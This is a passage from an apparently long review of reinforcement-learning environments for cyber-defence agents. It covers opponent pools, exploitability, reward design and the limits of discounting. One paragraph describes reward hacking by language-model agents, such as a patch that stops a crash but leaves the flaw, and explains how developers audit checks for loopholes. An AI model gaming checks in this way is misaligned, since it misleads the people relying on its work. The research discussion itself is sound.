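Leaving out users matters much more for blue. On a network without users, all activity is part of an attack, so an agent could learn to treat any activity as hostile and still get a perfect score. Mavroudis and colleagues list false alarms, user traffic and routine equipment failures as noise that a defender has to distinguish from attacks. Users also give blue a reason to limit its response. If nobody needs the servers, cutting every connection is an excellent defence, and the language-model defenders did this when they shut off a whole 30-host network.

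The simulated staff in CAGE 4 are a good start, but the hard cases for an analyst are legitimate activities that look like attacks. An administrator who logs in to forty machines on a Sunday night may be installing updates. A training environment could easily include such events, provided its designers know how often they happen, but most of that information is in private companies' logs.

### Opponents that can't be beaten once and forgotten

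Training red and blue together often fails to produce a good opponent for either side. One danger, familiar from StarCraft, is that the two sides keep switching strategies without improving. Suppose blue can watch either the email system or the remote-access gateway. The table gives invented figures for what red gains from an attack.

| | Red uses email | Red uses the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Blue watches email | 0 | 5 |
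| Blue watches the gateway | 10 | 0 |

If blue watches email, red learns to attack through the gateway. Blue then learns to watch the gateway, red goes back to email, and the cycle repeats. Blue can remove red's incentive to switch by choosing at random, watching email two thirds of the time and the gateway otherwise. Red then gains 3.33 on average whichever way it attacks.

Joint training can also collapse when one agent is so weak that the other has nothing to learn. Kunz and colleagues point out that blue's reward was the negative of red's, so blue got a nearly perfect reward for doing nothing whenever red was incompetent.

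Opponent pools address both problems by keeping old opponents. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, describe the usual method, called policy-space response oracles:

1. Start with a few red and a few blue policies, and run every pair in the simulator to see how well each side does.
2. Calculate the best mixture of existing policies for each side, as in the example with email and the gateway.
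3. Train a new red policy against blue's mixture and a new blue policy against red's.
4. Add both to the pools and repeat until neither new policy improves on what its side already had.

Keeping old attackers in the training pool helps prevent a blue agent from forgetting how to stop their attacks. *PoolFlip* (2025) reports that defenders trained this way responded successfully to an extended set of evolving attackers, though in an abstract security game.

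The method also yields a useful test. *Exploitability* is the most that either side could gain by changing its policy while the other stays the same:

$$\varepsilon = \max\left(\text{blue's best possible gain},\ \text{red's best possible gain}\right)$$

If blue always watches email and red always attacks through it, red scores 0 but could score 5 by switching, so $\varepsilon$ is 5. When both sides play their best mixtures, $\varepsilon$ is zero. $\varepsilon$ is a far more demanding measure than a score against a scripted attacker, because it depends on the worst attack anyone can find.

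Miles reports exploitability figures from BAE Systems, which measured only red's gain. In CAGE 2, training blue against a pool cut its exploitability from 39.52 to −12.50. In PrimAITE, exploitability fell by 81 percent, from 0.019 to 0.0036. Miles reads the negative figure as success, since red could not find a better attack. A perfect search would never return a negative number, because red can always keep the policy it has, so the −12.50 also means that the newly trained attacker was worse than those already in the pool. A better-trained attacker might have found a weakness. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) explains that finding the true best response is intractable in large networks, so measured exploitability depends on the strength of the attacker used to measure it.

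Pools also require a lot of simulation. With 40 policies on each side, there are 1,600 pairs to compare. If each comparison takes 100 episodes of 100 steps, the total is 16 million steps, or about four and a half hours in a gym at the assumed rate and five years on one emulated network. Lanier and colleagues simulate only the pairs that matter for the best mixture and predict the rest. On two simulators of cyber defence, their method gave the least exploitable results at the smallest simulation budget. Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, instead try to speed up each new policy's training with extra rewards along the way.

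### Rewards that ask for the right thing

Most cyber gyms give the defender a *dense* reward, which changes with every compromised host and every penalised action. The defender receives a *sparse* reward only in particular situations, such as when no host is compromised. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compared the two.

They used two gyms, Yawning Titan and MiniCAGE. In Yawning Titan, the attacker moved along a line of 2 to 50 hosts with attacks that never failed, and the defender could scan the network, restore a host or place a decoy. MiniCAGE is a faster version of the CAGE 2 network, and there they used the attacker that goes straight for the factory's server. They trained 25 agents for every combination of gym, network size and reward, and ran each agent for 1,000 episodes.

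Bates and colleagues compared agents by the number of compromised hosts, because agents with different rewards can't be compared by reward. Their count includes hosts that red took and blue recovered within the same time step, which the usual scoring misses. The table gives the average number of compromised hosts per step for agents trained with PPO. The agents in Yawning Titan could use decoys. The worst outcome was the loss of every host in Yawning Titan and a disruption of the factory's server in MiniCAGE.

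| Blue's reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE | MiniCAGE, worst 5% | Factory disruptions per MiniCAGE episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: +1 when the network is clean | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| Sparse: +1 when clean, −1 at the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 |
| Sparse: −1 at the worst outcome | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 |
| Dense: −1 per compromised host | 6.29 | – | – | – |
| Dense: the above plus action costs (in MiniCAGE, the standard CAGE 2 reward) | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 |

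In Yawning Titan, the two rewards for a clean network worked much better than the dense ones. On the 50-host network with the attacker moving first, all 25 agents trained with either of them found the best possible policy, and none of the agents with dense rewards did. The reward that only penalised losing every host did worst, probably because a half-competent defender seldom loses them all and otherwise gets no feedback to learn from. Bates and colleagues also tested whether the reward had to be positive, and found that agents that got 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise did about as well as those that got 1 and 0.

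"Sparse" is a slightly misleading name for the winning rewards, because each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network and the agent can earn the point from the first step. An attacker rewarded only at the end of a long intrusion must complete many steps before earning anything. Bates and colleagues don't claim that sparse rewards are better everywhere.

The Yawning Titan results support the paper's conclusion that sparse rewards give lower-risk policies, but the MiniCAGE results don't. In MiniCAGE, agents rewarded for a clean network did slightly better on average than those with the standard reward, but clearly worse in their worst 5 percent of cases. They mostly confined red to ordinary users' machines, and red had full control of company servers 1.3 times per episode instead of 21.8. But red disrupted the factory's server about once every four episodes, compared with once every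 33 under the standard reward. The simple reward treats any unclean network as equally bad, so agents get no signal that this server matters most. Adding a penalty for disruptions didn't help, as agents trained with it allowed 2.56 per episode.

Bates and colleagues also say that the agents used restoration sparingly without a penalty for it. In MiniCAGE, the agents restored company servers only 3 times in 100 steps, against 57 times under the standard reward, but they restored users' machines 63 times. In Yawning Titan with red moving first, they restored a host at every step, and no office could work with that much disruption. A sparse reward for keeping intruders out seems a good basis, but it also needs a firm limit on disruption, such as the availability rule in Kunz and colleagues' gym.

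Turn order also affected the results. When the gym chose at random who moved first, which is closer to reality, red held an average of 4.5 hosts against the best PPO agents in Yawning Titan, compared with fewer than 1 without the random order. Against agents trained with DQN, a different learning algorithm, red held an average of 1.2 hosts in the same random-order setting. The large difference between algorithms counts against the view that a better environment is all that is missing.

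For language-model agents, the main danger is *reward hacking*, where the agent satisfies the check without doing the task. A typical case is a software patch that stops the crash but leaves the flaw. Xiaomi's developers ran each check, audited the model's attempts and used adversarial tests to look for loopholes, before and during training. Any large set of generated tasks needs something similar, because 10,000 checks are too many for people to review by hand.

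### Consequences that arrive late

CyGIL's red agent lost a point for each program it used at each step and gained 99 for reaching its goal. This reward taught it to reach the goal quickly but not to avoid detection. Some environments do reward stealth. Miles describes red agents that researchers developed with the offensive security team of BT, the British telecoms company, for aims such as finding the stealthiest path to a target or remaining unnoticed for a long time. Miles gives results only for the fastest path, on networks of ten hosts.

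Slow campaigns are harder to include, partly for a mathematical reason. Bates and colleagues used episodes of 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, both common choices. If a step stood for one minute, an episode would last 1 hour 40 minutes. Lengthening it wouldn't be enough, because a loss one day later would have a weight of

$$0.99^{1440} \approx 0.0000005,$$

or about one two-millionth of the same loss now. A defender trained like this has no reason to care about an intruder who waits until tomorrow. For a loss after 30 days to count half as much as an immediate one, the discount factor would have to be about 0.999984, and learning usually gets much harder as it approaches 1. Designers could instead skip the quiet hours and let a step last until something happens, but then the agent needs a way to remember an odd login from three weeks ago.

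The harm from disruption also builds up over time. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) notes that researchers usually judge trained defenders by total reward and had not studied how these defenders affect a network's resilience, meaning how well it absorbs an attack and adapts afterwards. A defender that restores the same server every hour can score very well even if the repeated outages drive customers away.

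### What holds red back and what holds blue back

A red agent built on a language model can now learn useful skills by practising on thousands of real flaws, at a few dollars each, with an automatic check and no users or opponent. Networks of many connected services, which software still builds badly, remain scarce, as do defenders that penalise noisy attacks. An attacker trained without such a defender will probably be good at breaking in but bad at staying hidden. Gym-trained red agents also need so many steps that they can hardly do without simulators.

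An environment for training a defensive agent needs user activity, a varied attacker and a suitable penalty for disruption, even though these are hard to provide. Without user activity, the agent doesn't learn to tell legitimate work from intrusion. If the attacker doesn't vary, the agent learns to beat a script, and if the penalty for disruption is too low, it learns to restore a machine every minute. Generated networks and fast simulators don't solve any of these problems.

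The attacker, at least, is getting easier to supply because strong red agents now exist, but they are slow and expensive to train against. A GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy typically takes 15 hours and costs $168, so 1,000 practice attacks would cost $168,000. Developers would probably record some attacks and train cheaper agents to imitate them for everyday use. Each company still has to set its own price for disruption, which a red agent can't supply.
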